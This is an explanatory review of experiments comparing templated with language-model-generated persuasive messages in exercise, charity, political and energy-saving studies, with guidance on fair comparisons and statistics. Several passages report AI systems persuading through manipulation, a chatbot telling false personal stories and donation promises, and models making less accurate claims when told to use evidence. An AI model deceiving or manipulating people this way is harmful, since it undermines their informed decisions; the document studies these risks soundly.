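# Do generated messages persuade people better than templates, and what does that mean for trust?

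## What templated and generated messages are

Persuasive software tries to change what people think or do. Examples include apps that remind people to exercise, websites that ask for donations and chatbots that argue for a vaccine. For decades, people wrote all of its messages in advance. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can instead write each message as it is sent and respond to the reader's replies. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) surveys experiments on such systems and finds that they have frequently matched human persuaders and sometimes beaten them. But matching a human persuader does not show that a generated message works better than the prewritten reminder a phone would otherwise display, and the word "persuade" covers several effects that need not occur together.

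### One reminder, four ways

In its simplest form, a reminder to go for a walk is a fixed template that people write in advance and software sends unchanged. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-week study of exercise messages that used templates written by psychologists. One begins "Taking a 30-minute walk today could improve your heart health" and then promises more energy and a better mood. Another warns of weight gain and poor sleep. The wording isn't tailored to the reader, though the choice of template may be. In one arm of the study, a bandit algorithm, which tries several options and gradually favours those with good ratings, picked the template based partly on each person's questionnaire scores.

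Some templates leave blanks for software to fill. *Personalized Mobile App–Based Messaging and Step Tracking for Improving Walking Behavior* (Jang and Sohn, 2026) reports a 12-week trial in Seoul with a goal of 25,000 steps a week. A rule sorted walkers into three bands by their steps from Monday to Wednesday, and each band had its own core message. The software added the walker's name, step count and progress towards the goal, along with a suggestion suited to the season or neighbourhood. People past the halfway mark might read, "How about evening walks to enjoy cricket sounds?" Such a template can use only the facts its designers foresaw, so a walker with a sprained ankle is put in the same low band as someone who chose to stay at home.

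A language model writes each generated message for the occasion. Hofer and colleagues gave their model three questionnaire scores, the psychologists' templates as examples, and the participant's note about their day. The scores covered confidence about exercising, pressure from other people, and a leaning towards pursuing gains or avoiding losses. They instructed the model to choose a persuasive technique, refer to the person's situation, and match the length and tone of the note. In an invented example, someone who mentioned a bad night and an exam tomorrow might read that the half hour of exercise can wait and ten minutes round the block would be enough. One variant also included up to five earlier messages in the prompt. In another, the bandit chose the technique and the model only wrote the message.

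A generated message can also draw on what the model learned in training. Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026), in *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*, distinguish this embedded knowledge from situated knowledge, which developers supply through prompts or document searches. They also note that the output varies by chance, so developers can steer it only indirectly, through the information they provide. An editor can read every template before anyone receives it, but nobody can check millions of generated messages this way.

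Generated messages are often personalised, meaning fitted to known facts about the reader, but a message can be one without the other. The Seoul templates were personalised without a language model, and a model can write a single argument for a carbon tax that goes to everyone. Responsiveness, which is separate from both, means replying to what the user has just written. The generated messages in the exercise study were responsive, but each day the exchange ended after the participant wrote one note and the app sent one reply. Participants compared it to keeping a journal, and two of the nine the researchers interviewed wanted to ask the system for clarification.

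In a live conversation, a model can adapt its message to what the person says. If the walker objects that her knee hurts, it can propose a flat route, and if the real problem turns out to be boredom, it can try a different approach. Each answer gives the model information that no questionnaire had collected. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, see a new kind of risk in this. A system can adjust its tactics to each reply, and over a long exchange it can influence a person in steps too small to notice.

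### Persuasion before language models

Health researchers were tailoring messages to individual readers long before AI could generate them. *One size does not fit all* (1999) argued for this approach. *Design and evaluation protocol of "FATaintPHAT"*, which describes a program to prevent weight gain in adolescents, lists the usual components: a questionnaire, a library of prewritten feedback, and rules that match answers to passages. Readers saw a continuous text that looked as if someone had written it for them.

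*Does tailoring matter?* (2007) pooled 57 studies of printed material, with 58,454 participants, and found a small but real link between tailoring and change in behaviour, with a correlation of 0.074. Before language models, a system called STOP, described in *Lessons from a failure*, went further than combining prewritten passages. It used natural language generation, which then meant hand-built rules for composing sentences, to write each smoker a short letter based on a four-page questionnaire. In a trial with 2,553 smokers, people who received a standard letter were just as likely to quit as those who received a tailored one.

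Smartphones also let programmes choose when to send messages. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* reanalyses data from HeartSteps, a walking programme that followed 37 adults for 42 days and could send suggestions up to five times a day. The app used sensor data to tailor the suggestions and sent none if the user was already walking.

Wang, Shi and colleagues then studied persuasion in conversation in *Persuasion for Good* (2019). They paired online workers and asked one of each pair to persuade the other to give part of their pay to the charity Save the Children. They collected 1,017 dialogues between people and labelled ten persuasion strategies in 300 of them. Seven were appeals, such as citing the charity's record, telling a personal story or asking for a small sum before a larger one. The other three were types of question, such as asking whether the other person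 had children.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, used this material to build a scripted chatbot called Jessie and tested it on 790 people. The program sorted each user reply into one of 14 types and followed an agenda to choose its next move. Its opening questions were templates. For its appeals, it searched the 2019 dialogues for similar moments and reused what the human persuader had typed. The researchers decided against generating replies with a model, partly because they had too few dialogues to train one well. About 45 percent of participants donated. One complained that Jessie "wouldn't take my answer and kept asking repeatedly", a typical problem when a scripted program misclassifies a reply. *Seamlessly Integrating Factual Information and Social Content with Persuasive Dialogue*, published in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, built on the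 same dialogues and tried to make the agenda less rigid by adding factual answers and small talk.

### Liking, believing, acting and trusting

A message can succeed in four ways, which reports of "persuasiveness" often fail to distinguish. People may like it (rate it as helpful or convincing), change their minds, act by walking or donating, or come to trust whoever sent it. The walking studies above measured different kinds of success. Hofer and colleagues mainly used a daily helpfulness rating from 1 to 5, while Jang and Sohn counted steps. Noels and colleagues separate direct outcomes of persuasion from proxy indicators, and a rating of how persuasive a message seems is a proxy.

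Ratings of persuasiveness can be a poor guide to what people do. Shi and colleagues asked people how persuasive Jessie was and also recorded whether they gave money, using the sum each person entered privately at the end because it could differ from what they had promised in the chat. Among participants who believed what the label told them about Jessie's identity, the two measures correlated at 0.15, which means they shared about 2 percent of their variation (0.15 squared). Ratings of competence (0.20) and warmth (0.17) correlated slightly more strongly with giving, and ratings of engagement (0.03) hardly correlated with it at all.

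Older research on tailoring supports the same conclusion. *The Efficacy of Tailored Interventions* reviewed 20 studies and found that people preferred tailored material, read more of it and remembered more, yet it outperformed standard material in only half of the studies. *How effective is tailored print communication?* found that tailoring produced more behaviour change in six of eight comparisons, but its advantage in reading and remembering was again more consistent. Evidence that users prefer generated messages doesn't establish whether they also read, remember or act on them more.

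### Manipulation and warranted trust

Noels and colleagues use "persuasion" to mean an intentional attempt to change someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a particular direction. El-Sayed and colleagues divide persuasion into rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making. Deception, which means planting a false belief, is one form of manipulation, but playing on someone's guilt can also be manipulative, even if every sentence is true.

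El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and also shames the client about her body. Rational persuasion can also lead to harm, such as when sound reasons persuade someone to serve a child a nutritious meal that contains an ingredient the child is allergic to. Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation has to be covert.

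Templated messages are not inherently more honest than generated ones. One of the psychologists' walking templates reads "Many others in your group are meeting their walking goals". That is useful information if someone has checked the group's figures, but it is false if few people in the group are meeting their goals. Jessie's messages are a clearer example, since they included promises to donate and personal stories, among them one about a brother and birthday presents. These may well have been true of the people who first typed them, but they were false coming from Jessie, a program with no brother and no money to donate.

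Trust is a readiness to rely on the sender. It is warranted if it matches how reliable the system is and whose interests it serves. A walking app from a shoe company, for example, may give accurate advice about heart health but less dependable advice about how often to replace trainers. High trust ratings cannot show that the trust is warranted. In one experiment, 36 percent of the people who chatted with a partner labelled "Jessie (bot)" still thought they were talking to a human. Across the whole experiment, people who thought their partner was human found it warmer and more sincere and were more likely to donate, so mistaking the sender for a human went together with greater trust in it.

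Persuasion knowledge is what people know about persuasion tactics, which they use to recognise and resist them. A shopper who doubts a "last chance" offer after seeing it three weeks running is using persuasion knowledge. The term comes from the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright. Their model, as Vonschallen and colleagues summarise it, also covers what each party knows about the other and about the topic.

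Reactance is the urge to resist when people feel their freedom to decide is threatened. For example, a fifth reminder to walk may provoke it in someone who was already about to go. People can feel reactance without noticing a persuasion tactic, and those who do notice one may not mind.

### How to read the effect sizes

Studies of attitudes often use a scale from 0 (completely against) to 100 (completely in favour) and report shifts in percentage points. Noels and colleagues cite a large study in which a single message from a language model moved attitudes to policies by about 6 points compared with a control group. If the control group averaged 50, people who read the message averaged about 56. This average doesn't show how many people changed their minds, because it would be the same if every reader moved 6 points or if one in ten moved 60 and the rest didn't move.

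A standardised effect is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. A six-point difference on a scale with a standard deviation of 30 is an effect of 0.2, which researchers conventionally call small. The same arithmetic works for yes-or-no outcomes. The *Study protocol for iQuit in Practice*, written for a trial of support for quitting smoking, cites a meta-analysis in which 20 percent of people who received tailored material quit, against 14 percent in the comparison groups. If each quitter counts as 1 and everyone else as 0, the standard deviation is about 0.37. Dividing 0.06 by 0.37 gives 0.16, which matches the average effect reported in the meta-analysis. Calling this effect "small" can mislead, because it means six more people in every hundred quit smoking.

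An odds ratio compares odds instead of percentages. Odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who do not, so the quit rates above give odds of 20/80, or 0.25, and 14/86, or 0.163. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.54, and a ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Quitting was only 43 percent more common (20 against 14), so reading the ratio as "54 percent more likely", as people often do, exaggerates the difference. The exaggeration grows as the outcome becomes more common.

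In Jang and Sohn's trial, walkers with and without personal messages met the weekly goal equally often, 87 percent of the time. The odds ratio was 1.12, with a 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the values that fit the data) from 0.29 to 4.37. Starting from 87 percent, those limits correspond to success rates of about 66 and 97 percent, so the trial is compatible with the messages either helping or harming substantially on this measure.

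## How to compare the two fairly

A developer who replaces an app's templates with a language model changes more than the wording. Generated messages are often longer, contain more facts, draw on personal data and respond to what the user has just written. In the exercise study by Hofer and colleagues, for example, only the generated messages took account of participants' daily notes. If the generated messages do better, any of these differences could explain why.

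A company choosing between two finished systems can compare them as they are, but testing the general claim that generated text persuades better requires changing one thing at a time. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether adding two facts to the template would have produced the same gain.

### One difference at a time

The table lists eight differences that often occur together, with a comparison that isolates each.

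| Difference | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Wording | A template and a generated message with the same facts, length and tactic, neither of them personalised |
| Amount of information | Two generated messages of equal length, one with many checkable facts and one with few |
| Length | A short and a long message that make the same points |
| Responsiveness | The same model with and without access to what the user has just written |
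| Personalisation | The same model with and without stored facts about the reader |
| Choice of tactic | The same model with different tactics, which the researchers assign at random |
| Time spent | The template alone, and the template followed by a writing task on the same topic that lasts as long as the chat would |
| What users are told about the author | The same message labelled as the work of an AI, labelled as the work of a person, or unlabelled |

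Some of these comparisons are easy to arrange. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had language models argue about politics with 76,977 people in Britain. To test personalisation, they gave only some of the models information about the participant. Personalisation added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, averaged over three ways of using the information. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) divides personalisation into style and context. In its experiment, 240 people ranked stocks with an AI's advice. One group received both kinds of personalisation, one received neither, and the other two received one kind each. The recommendation and the evidence were the same for every group. Labels are even easier to test. The experiment in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) varied what readers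 were told about the author and measured their support for a policy before and after they read the message.

Length is harder to control. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, wanted models to write messages as short as those of champion debaters, about 51 words on average. Models told to keep to that length complied only loosely, so the researchers reset the target every day:

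next target = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

Here E is the average length the researchers wanted, M is the average so far and p is the share of the planned sample already collected. If they wanted an average of 51 words and the first 40 percent of messages averaged 60, the next target would be (51 − 24) / 0.6, or 45 words. This matches the average length across groups but not the length of individual messages. The researchers also slowed the models to human writing speed, and the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The comparison therefore tests length, speed and information together.

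Tactics raise a similar problem. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a model to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be persuasive. But the instruction also changed how many claims the models made and how accurate those claims were. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts and evidence and fewer than 10 under the other instructions, while the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent.

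Researchers can at least check what else differs between the messages they compare. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had a model explain its predictions, such as whether a student would pass a class, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Average word counts and reading levels were similar across the three, but the extremely persuasive explanations contained exaggerated and manipulative language, so they differed from the neutral ones in more than persuasive strength.

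### Many messages and strong templates

If researchers match one template and one generated message on everything in the table, they still learn only about those two messages. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) makes the general point that researchers could have chosen other stimuli, just as they could have recruited other participants. To draw conclusions about messages they didn't test, they need a statistical model that allows for variation between messages as well as between people.

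Recruiting more people doesn't reduce the error that comes from testing only a few messages. If the true effects of messages of the same kind vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, testing one message per group gives the measured gap a standard error (its typical chance error) of 2 × √2, or about 2.8 points, from the choice of messages alone. A real advantage of 3 points could easily be measured as 0 or 6. With 20 messages per group, this error falls to about 0.6 points.

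A language model that writes a new message for each person produces hundreds of messages in a single study, while everyone in the template group may read the same one. The result then depends heavily on how good that template is. The generated messages aren't fully varied either, because they often share a model and a prompt. The 2025 political experiments avoided much of this problem by using 19 models, eight persuasion strategies and 707 issues.

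O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of older kinds of messages, covering 30 choices such as whether to tell a story or whether to stress gains or losses. The average differences were small. A study that compares one generated message with one template can therefore mistake a peculiarity of either message for an effect of the method that produced it.

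The template must also be one that a competent organisation would send. Noels and colleagues report that a strong generic message often persuades nearly as well as a personalised one, so a weak template can make personalisation look more valuable than it is. If researchers choose the best of 20 generated drafts, the people writing the template should be able to test 20 drafts too, and they should have the same facts as the model. The 2026 study of debaters gave the debaters this kind of chance by letting them vote on which issues to argue, paying them for about eight hours of research and offering bonuses for persuading people.

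In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan and Verberne (2026) recommend that persuasion experiments also include an untailored AI assistant. For messages, this suggests three groups, which would receive a good template, the same generated message for everyone, or a personalised generated message. Comparing the first two groups shows what generation adds, and comparing the last two shows what personal data add.

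### Control groups and follow-ups

If a template and a generated message do equally well, they may both work or both be useless. A control group that receives no message can distinguish these cases, because it shows what people would have thought or done anyway. But it can't show whether the content of a chat mattered, since just spending ten minutes with a responsive system might change how people answer.

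An active control deals with this by giving people a similar activity without the persuasion. In the debater study, Hackenburg and colleagues had the control group chat with ChatGPT about a neutral, non-political topic. Any change that comes from chatting with an AI or answering the same questions twice should appear in both groups, so comparing them removes it. But someone whose partner has just argued for a policy can still guess which answer the researchers hope to see.

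A later follow-up makes that explanation less likely, because people have little reason to keep giving a polite answer months afterwards. It also shows how much of the effect lasts. Noels and colleagues found that such follow-ups are rare. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. The debater study followed up after five to ten months. By then, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI's lead was still detectable, but it had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. For an app that sends messages every day, a long study can also show whether generated messages keep their appeal once the novelty wears off.

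People who leave a study can distort its result. If a dull template makes everyone except keen walkers quit, the remaining readers will walk a lot and the template will look better than it is. In two of the four debater experiments, people who had talked to an AI were less likely to drop out. The researchers recalculated the results under worst-case assumptions about who had left, and the AI's advantage remained. The 2025 study replaced missing final answers with each person's original opinion, which assumes that those who left hadn't changed their minds.

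### Why ratings cannot stand in for behaviour

Ratings of the chatbot Jessie were only weakly related to donations, and the messages people say they prefer can also be a poor guide to what persuades them. El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues tested this with ads for a travel article in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* Language models wrote one ad for a general audience and three personalised versions for each of four groups: men, women, adults aged 18 to 24 and adults aged 55 or over. One version adapted the tone to the group, another added themes such as nostalgia, and the third stressed parts of the article that might suit the group.

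The researchers ran the ads on Meta's platforms in the United Kingdom and counted interactions such as likes, shares and comments. They also surveyed 800 people, 200 for each group, asking which ad appealed to them most, which would appeal most to people like them, and which they would be most likely to engage with online.

Men, women and young adults favoured the general ad on all three questions, but in the live test no ad did significantly better or worse with these groups. Among women, the general ad had the lowest engagement, at 21 percent of those who saw it, compared with 25 to 27 percent for the others. Older adults thought their peers would prefer the ad with the adapted tone, but it was the only version that significantly reduced engagement in the researchers' analysis, at 14 percent compared with 19 percent for the general ad. Older adults' own favourite, the ad with added themes,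 did slightly better than the rest at 20 percent, so their preferences weren't always misleading.

The study has several weaknesses. Meta's testing tool divides users between ads, but an algorithm then decides which of those users see them, so differences in engagement may partly reflect different audiences. The researchers tested only one article and one ad of each kind per group. With about 600 people per ad, they could reliably detect only gaps of at least six or seven points, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the ads worked equally well. A like also doesn't show that someone bought anything or changed their mind. Still, anyone who had used the survey to choose an ad would have had little reason to expect that ad to do best.

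Ratings of how effective a message seems can help researchers discard poor drafts, but they can't establish which of two good ones changes behaviour. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.41 between these ratings and people's attitudes after correcting for measurement error, which amounts to 17 percent of the variation. Some of this link could arise because people who already like exercise rate every message about it highly, which wouldn't help anyone choose between two messages. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which changes to a charity chatbot's emotional language and personality affected trust and empathy without consistently changing donations.

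Measured attitudes may be a better guide, although the evidence conflicts. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compares results from 317 studies and finds that the relative success of different kinds of message was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) finds no such match when AI models asked people to sign real petitions. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effects on support for a petition and on signing it correlated at only 0.05. In a second experiment, with eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was 0.18.

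Correlations based on so few points are very uncertain. For the second experiment, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.8, so the relationship could still be strong. The reversal for one strategy is more informative. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for gaining signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. A campaign that needs people to act could therefore choose the wrong message if it relies on a study that measures only attitudes.

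### How many people a study needs

Detecting small differences takes many participants. *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* gives the standard formula for the number of people in each of two equal groups:

n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / δ²

Here δ is the gap the researchers want to detect and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. The value of z₁ depends on how much risk of a false alarm they accept, and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5 percent level. The value of z₂ depends on the study's power, meaning its chance of detecting the gap if it is real, and is 0.84 for 80 percent power. For a gap of 3 points on a 0 to 100 scale and a standard deviation of 25, the calculation is:

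n = 2 × 25² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 3² ≈ 1,090 people per group

Measuring everyone's attitude beforehand can reduce the required sample size, because adjusting for people's first answers removes much of the variation in their later ones. If the two answers have a correlation of ρ, the adjustment multiplies the required sample size by 1 − ρ². With a correlation of 0.8, this factor is 0.36, which reduces the requirement to about 390 people per group.

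The number of people needed also depends on how researchers use the first answer, as Clifton, Birks and Clifton (2018) explain in *Comparing different ways of calculating sample size for two independent means*. Subtracting it from the second answer multiplies the original number by 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two answers. That gives about 440 people here. If ρ is below 0.5, subtraction requires more people than ignoring the first answer.

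All of these inputs are assumptions. If the correlation is 0.5, the study needs about 820 people per group instead of 390. Halving the gap to be detected quadruples the number of people needed. Detecting the 0.43-point effect that personalisation added in the 2025 experiments would take about 19,000 people per group, even with a correlation of 0.8. The formula also leaves out dropout and the variation between messages, so a real study needs extra people and many different messages.

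### A checklist for any study

1. What differed between the groups besides who or what wrote the text?
2. Was the template a good one, and did its writers have the same facts and the same chance to revise?
3. How many different messages did each group see, and did the analysis allow for differences between them?
4. Did the researchers assign people at random, and what did the control group do?
5. Did they measure ratings, attitudes or actions?
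6. What is the smallest difference the study could reliably detect?
7. How many people left each group before the end?
8. When did the researchers last measure the effect, and how much of it remained?

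## Generated messages against templates in habit-change programmes

Apps that encourage exercise or saving energy already send template messages, so developers can directly test what a language model adds. In four recent experiments, people rated generated messages as more helpful, wrote better plans with a model's help, or grew more positive about exercise. Only one found a clear improvement in behaviour, and its comparison groups received no advice.

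### Five ways to write a daily message

The most direct comparison is Hofer and colleagues' exercise study. Each day for 28 days, after the participants (mostly university students) wrote their note, the app randomly picked one of five methods to produce its reply. Everyone could therefore receive messages from all five methods, without knowing which method produced each one. This strengthens the design, because someone who rates everything generously does so for every method.

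Each message used one of four techniques: stressing the benefits of walking, stressing the costs of not walking, comparing the reader with other people, or asking the reader to track their own activity. The table shows average helpfulness ratings. Its last two columns come from interviews in which nine participants ranked ten of their own messages from best (1) to worst (10), before and after learning how the app had produced them.

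| Method | What chose the technique | Used the daily note | Helpfulness (1–5) | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random template | Chance | No | 2.62 | 7.11 | 6.72 |
| Template chosen by bandit | Bandit | No | 2.76 | 7.23 | 6.64 |
| Model alone | Model | Yes | 3.79 | 3.49 | 4.12 |
| Model with message history | Model | Yes | 3.89 | 2.74 | 2.57 |
| Bandit and model | Bandit | Yes | 3.79 | 3.84 | 4.02 |

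Song, Hofer and colleagues (2025) analysed the same 941 ratings in more detail in *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*. After they adjusted for technique, mood, stress and the day of the study, templates still scored about one point lower than messages from the model alone. That is a large gap on a five-point scale. Giving the model a history of earlier messages made no detectable difference.

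### Why the algorithm added nothing

The average rating was 3.79 whether the technique was chosen by the model or by the bandit, which learns from ratings. The researchers had expected the bandit combined with the model to do best. With templates, the bandit scored 0.14 points higher than random choice, a difference that could be due to chance.

One reason is that the choice of technique mattered much less than whether a model wrote the message. In the adjusted analysis, messages about benefits scored 0.23 points above requests to track activity, while comparisons with other people scored 0.22 below and messages about costs 0.30 below. Switching from an equal mix of the four techniques to messages about benefits alone would raise the average by only about 0.3 points. The model already stressed benefits in 60 to 70 percent of its messages without the bandit, which left little to improve. Each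 version of the bandit also had fewer than 200 ratings to learn from, and it used some of them to try less popular techniques.

The bandit's formula also limited what it could learn. Song and colleagues give it as:

predicted rating = Xβ + γ

X stands for the person's questionnaire scores that day, β for the weight of each score, and γ for the average advantage of a technique. The personal part, Xβ, adds the same amount to all four techniques, so only γ determines how they rank. The bandit could learn that stressing benefits works best in general, but not that it suits one reader while comparisons suit another. That would require a term that combines the scores with the technique. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether matching techniques to people would help, although Song and colleagues did look for such matches in the finished data and found no clear ones.

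The bandit algorithm made the messages more varied, which some interviewees valued. One of them thought that people left to choose for themselves would stick to a single approach and never discover the others.

### A generic reply to a personal note

Participants wrote their daily note whether or not the app was going to use it. One remembered writing a whole paragraph and getting a reply that only asked for the number of minutes walked. After another shared the death of a close relative, the app sent a generic message. Interviewees felt ignored when they got such replies. They were pleased when a reply responded to what they had written, as when someone mentioned four things and the reply dealt with each.

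Hofer and colleagues' explanation is that people who put effort into a note expect a similarly detailed reply. Asking for a note implies that what the person writes will matter. People therefore have more reason to be annoyed by a generic message when it answers a personal note than when they receive it without having written anything.

This explanation also limits what the ratings show about templates. An ordinary reminder app doesn't ask how the user's day went, so users can't be disappointed that its templates ignore their answer. Here, the app asked every day and ignored the answer on about two days in five. Participants could also compare the templates with the responsive messages they received on other days. Both features of the design probably lowered the templates' ratings below what the same texts would have received as plain reminders.

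The templates were also much shorter. Song and colleagues acknowledge that length and richness may themselves have made the generated messages seem personal. A stronger comparison would have used longer templates and included prewritten replies for common situations such as illness, exams or bereavement.

### What changed when people learned the methods

After the researchers explained the five methods, the interviewees still preferred generated messages by a wide margin. But messages from the model alone became less popular, and templates chosen by the bandit became more popular. One participant trusted "the learning system" more than "just normal AI", although the wording of the messages hadn't changed. Hofer and colleagues suggest that people judged the messages against what they expected from each method.

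These shifts are fragile because they come from nine interviewees and two messages per method. If one person had moved both messages written by the model alone down five or six places, that would be enough to produce the largest shift, from 3.49 to 4.12.

### Ratings from those who stayed

The study's main result is a rating of how helpful people found the messages. The researchers didn't report how much anyone walked.

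Of the 93 people who enrolled, only 54 completed at least one daily assessment and 28 completed the final questionnaire. The 941 ratings are 62 percent of the 1,512 that those 54 people could have given in 28 days. Because the app chose the method separately each day, dropout is unlikely to have favoured one method over another. But the people who kept using the app may like this kind of message more than those who gave up, so the averages may not apply to the wider public.

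Song and colleagues compared the motivation of the 28 finishers before and after the study. Afterwards, the finishers reported less guilt about not exercising but agreed more strongly that exercise is a waste of time. Neither change remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions tested. The final questionnaire also fell in an exam period. Even a clear change would have been hard to interpret, because everyone had received a mixture of templates and generated messages.

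### Advice on saving electricity and hot water

In *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded electricity and hot-water use for four weeks among 233 students in university dormitories in Beijing, then sent the students five weekly messages through a chatbot.

All the students received a report on their own use that compared it with that of similar students. They differed in what came with it:

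- The text group opened the report through a link.
- The image group saw the same report as a picture in the chat.
- The advice group saw the picture along with generated suggestions.

Each suggestion came with an everyday situation for carrying it out and a rough equivalent of the saving in familiar terms. The system wrote each one using the student's profile, recent consumption, earlier suggestions and any comments on them. It drew partly on a library of tips that the researchers had compiled from 3,219 public documents. A researcher checked every suggestion for safety before it went out.

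Electricity use fell by 32.4 percent in the advice group, compared with 14.1 percent in the text group and 16.0 percent in the image group. The advice group used 0.49 kilowatt-hours less per room per day than the image group (p = 0.023, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise about twice in a hundred trials if the advice made no difference). Its lead over the text group grew from 8.4 percentage points in the first week to 18.3 points over the first two weeks combined, and stayed close to that level until the end.

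The result for hot water was inconclusive. Use fell by 14.1 percent in the advice group, 11.5 percent in the image group and 4.3 percent in the text group. The advice group used 3.6 litres less per person per day than the text group (p = 0.087), but only one litre less than the image group (p = 0.627). The image group is the better comparison because its members saw the report in the same format as the advice group. Li and colleagues suggest that electricity is easier to save because a shorter shower means giving up some comfort and turning off an unused light does not.

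Li and colleagues also analysed the messages' wording. Planning made up 19.2 percent of the content in the advice group and 0.4 percent in the other two. Mentions of particular appliances rose from 3.8 to 16.4 percent. The generated part told students what to do next, and in what situation, while the rest of the message mostly described gaps in consumption and offered encouragement. The researchers think this spared students the work of turning a consumption figure into a plan.

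This difference in content makes the trial a weak test of generated text against templates. The text and image groups received no advice, which a fixed list of tips could also have provided. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of richer content, practical advice, weekly updating and novelty. The trial shows that people saved more electricity when their usage reports included generated advice than when they included none, but not whether a well-written tip sheet would have worked just as well.

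Another weakness is that students entered their own meter readings and shower bills in the chatbot. A weekly consistency check flagged fewer than 1 percent of the electricity records it could compare. Screenshots in a pilot study had shown no systematic errors, but the researchers didn't collect them in the main trial. They also excluded people with too many missing or invalid entries, which left 169 students in the electricity analysis. Exclusion rates were similar across the groups, and the electricity result remained when the researchers accounted for selective dropout.

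The generated advice cost about eight dollars per student at the model prices of the time and saved about two dollars in utility bills. Model prices have since fallen sharply.

An earlier survey by some of the same researchers shows that people's opinions of a message can be a poor guide to its effects. In *Potential of large language model-powered nudges*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2025) collected 1,416 valid responses from students. Intention to save water and energy averaged 3.63 out of 5 among students who saw no message, 3.79 among those who saw usage statistics, and 3.93 among those who also saw generated suggestions. The paper's summary reports an 88.6 percent advantage for the generated suggestions. That figure comes from dividing one small gain by another, since the statistics raised intentions by 4.4 percent and the suggestions raised them by a further 3.9 percent, or 0.14 points.

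Students in the survey ranked the generated suggestions as the least important part of the message, and 65.6 percent put the usage statistics first. But in the dormitories, adding suggestions to a usage report roughly doubled the electricity saving. The two studies involved different students, but a designer who had relied on the survey rankings might have cut the suggestions.

### Turning a goal into a plan

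Schimpf, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, separately tested some of the things a model can add. They asked 543 people in Britain to choose a personal goal, such as running a marathon or learning a programming language, and plan how to pursue it. Each person used one of five chatbots.

The simplest of the five versions worked like a form, with one message about good goals and another about good plans. The second was a scripted chatbot that took people through the same task step by step, with fixed questions and examples. The other three kept the chatbot's steps and added generated text. One offered suggestions based on what the user had written, one gave feedback on the user's answers, and one did both.

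Raters scored the goals for a time frame and a measurable result. They scored the plans for a clear action, a cue to start it, a link between the two, and a time or place.

| Chatbot | Goal score (0–4) | Plan score (0–4) | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | 2.15 | 0.85 | 5.87 |
| Scripted steps | 2.74 | 2.11 | 5.56 |
| Steps with generated suggestions | 2.63 | 1.79 | 5.52 |
| Steps with generated feedback | 3.41 | 3.29 | 5.36 |
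| Steps with suggestions and feedback | 3.62 | 3.24 | 5.22 |

The scripted chatbot, which used no language model, raised the average plan score by 1.26 points over the form, and generated feedback raised it by another 1.18. Suggestions alone didn't help, even though they were tailored to the user's topic, such as examples about marathon training for someone who wanted to run a marathon. The feedback chatbot instead identified what was missing from an answer and asked for it. If someone planned to start "this evening", the scripted chatbot moved on, while the feedback chatbot asked for a more definite cue.

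Part of this improvement came from the study's design, because the researchers instructed the model to keep asking until a goal had a clear date and a measurable outcome, and the raters then gave points for a time frame and measurability. A form with required fields for the date and the measure might achieve some of the same gain, but the model can check an answer in ordinary language, whatever the goal is.

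The full chatbot produced better plans than the form, but its users had weaker intentions to act, by about half a standard deviation. Schimpf and colleagues suggest that working out the details may have shown people how much effort their goal would take, or that the questioning may have made the goal feel less like their own. If people were becoming more realistic, the drop could be useful, since it might spare them a goal they would later abandon. The researchers didn't follow up with participants, so nobody knows whether the better plans made up for the weaker intentions.

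### Bloom: a coach without extra steps

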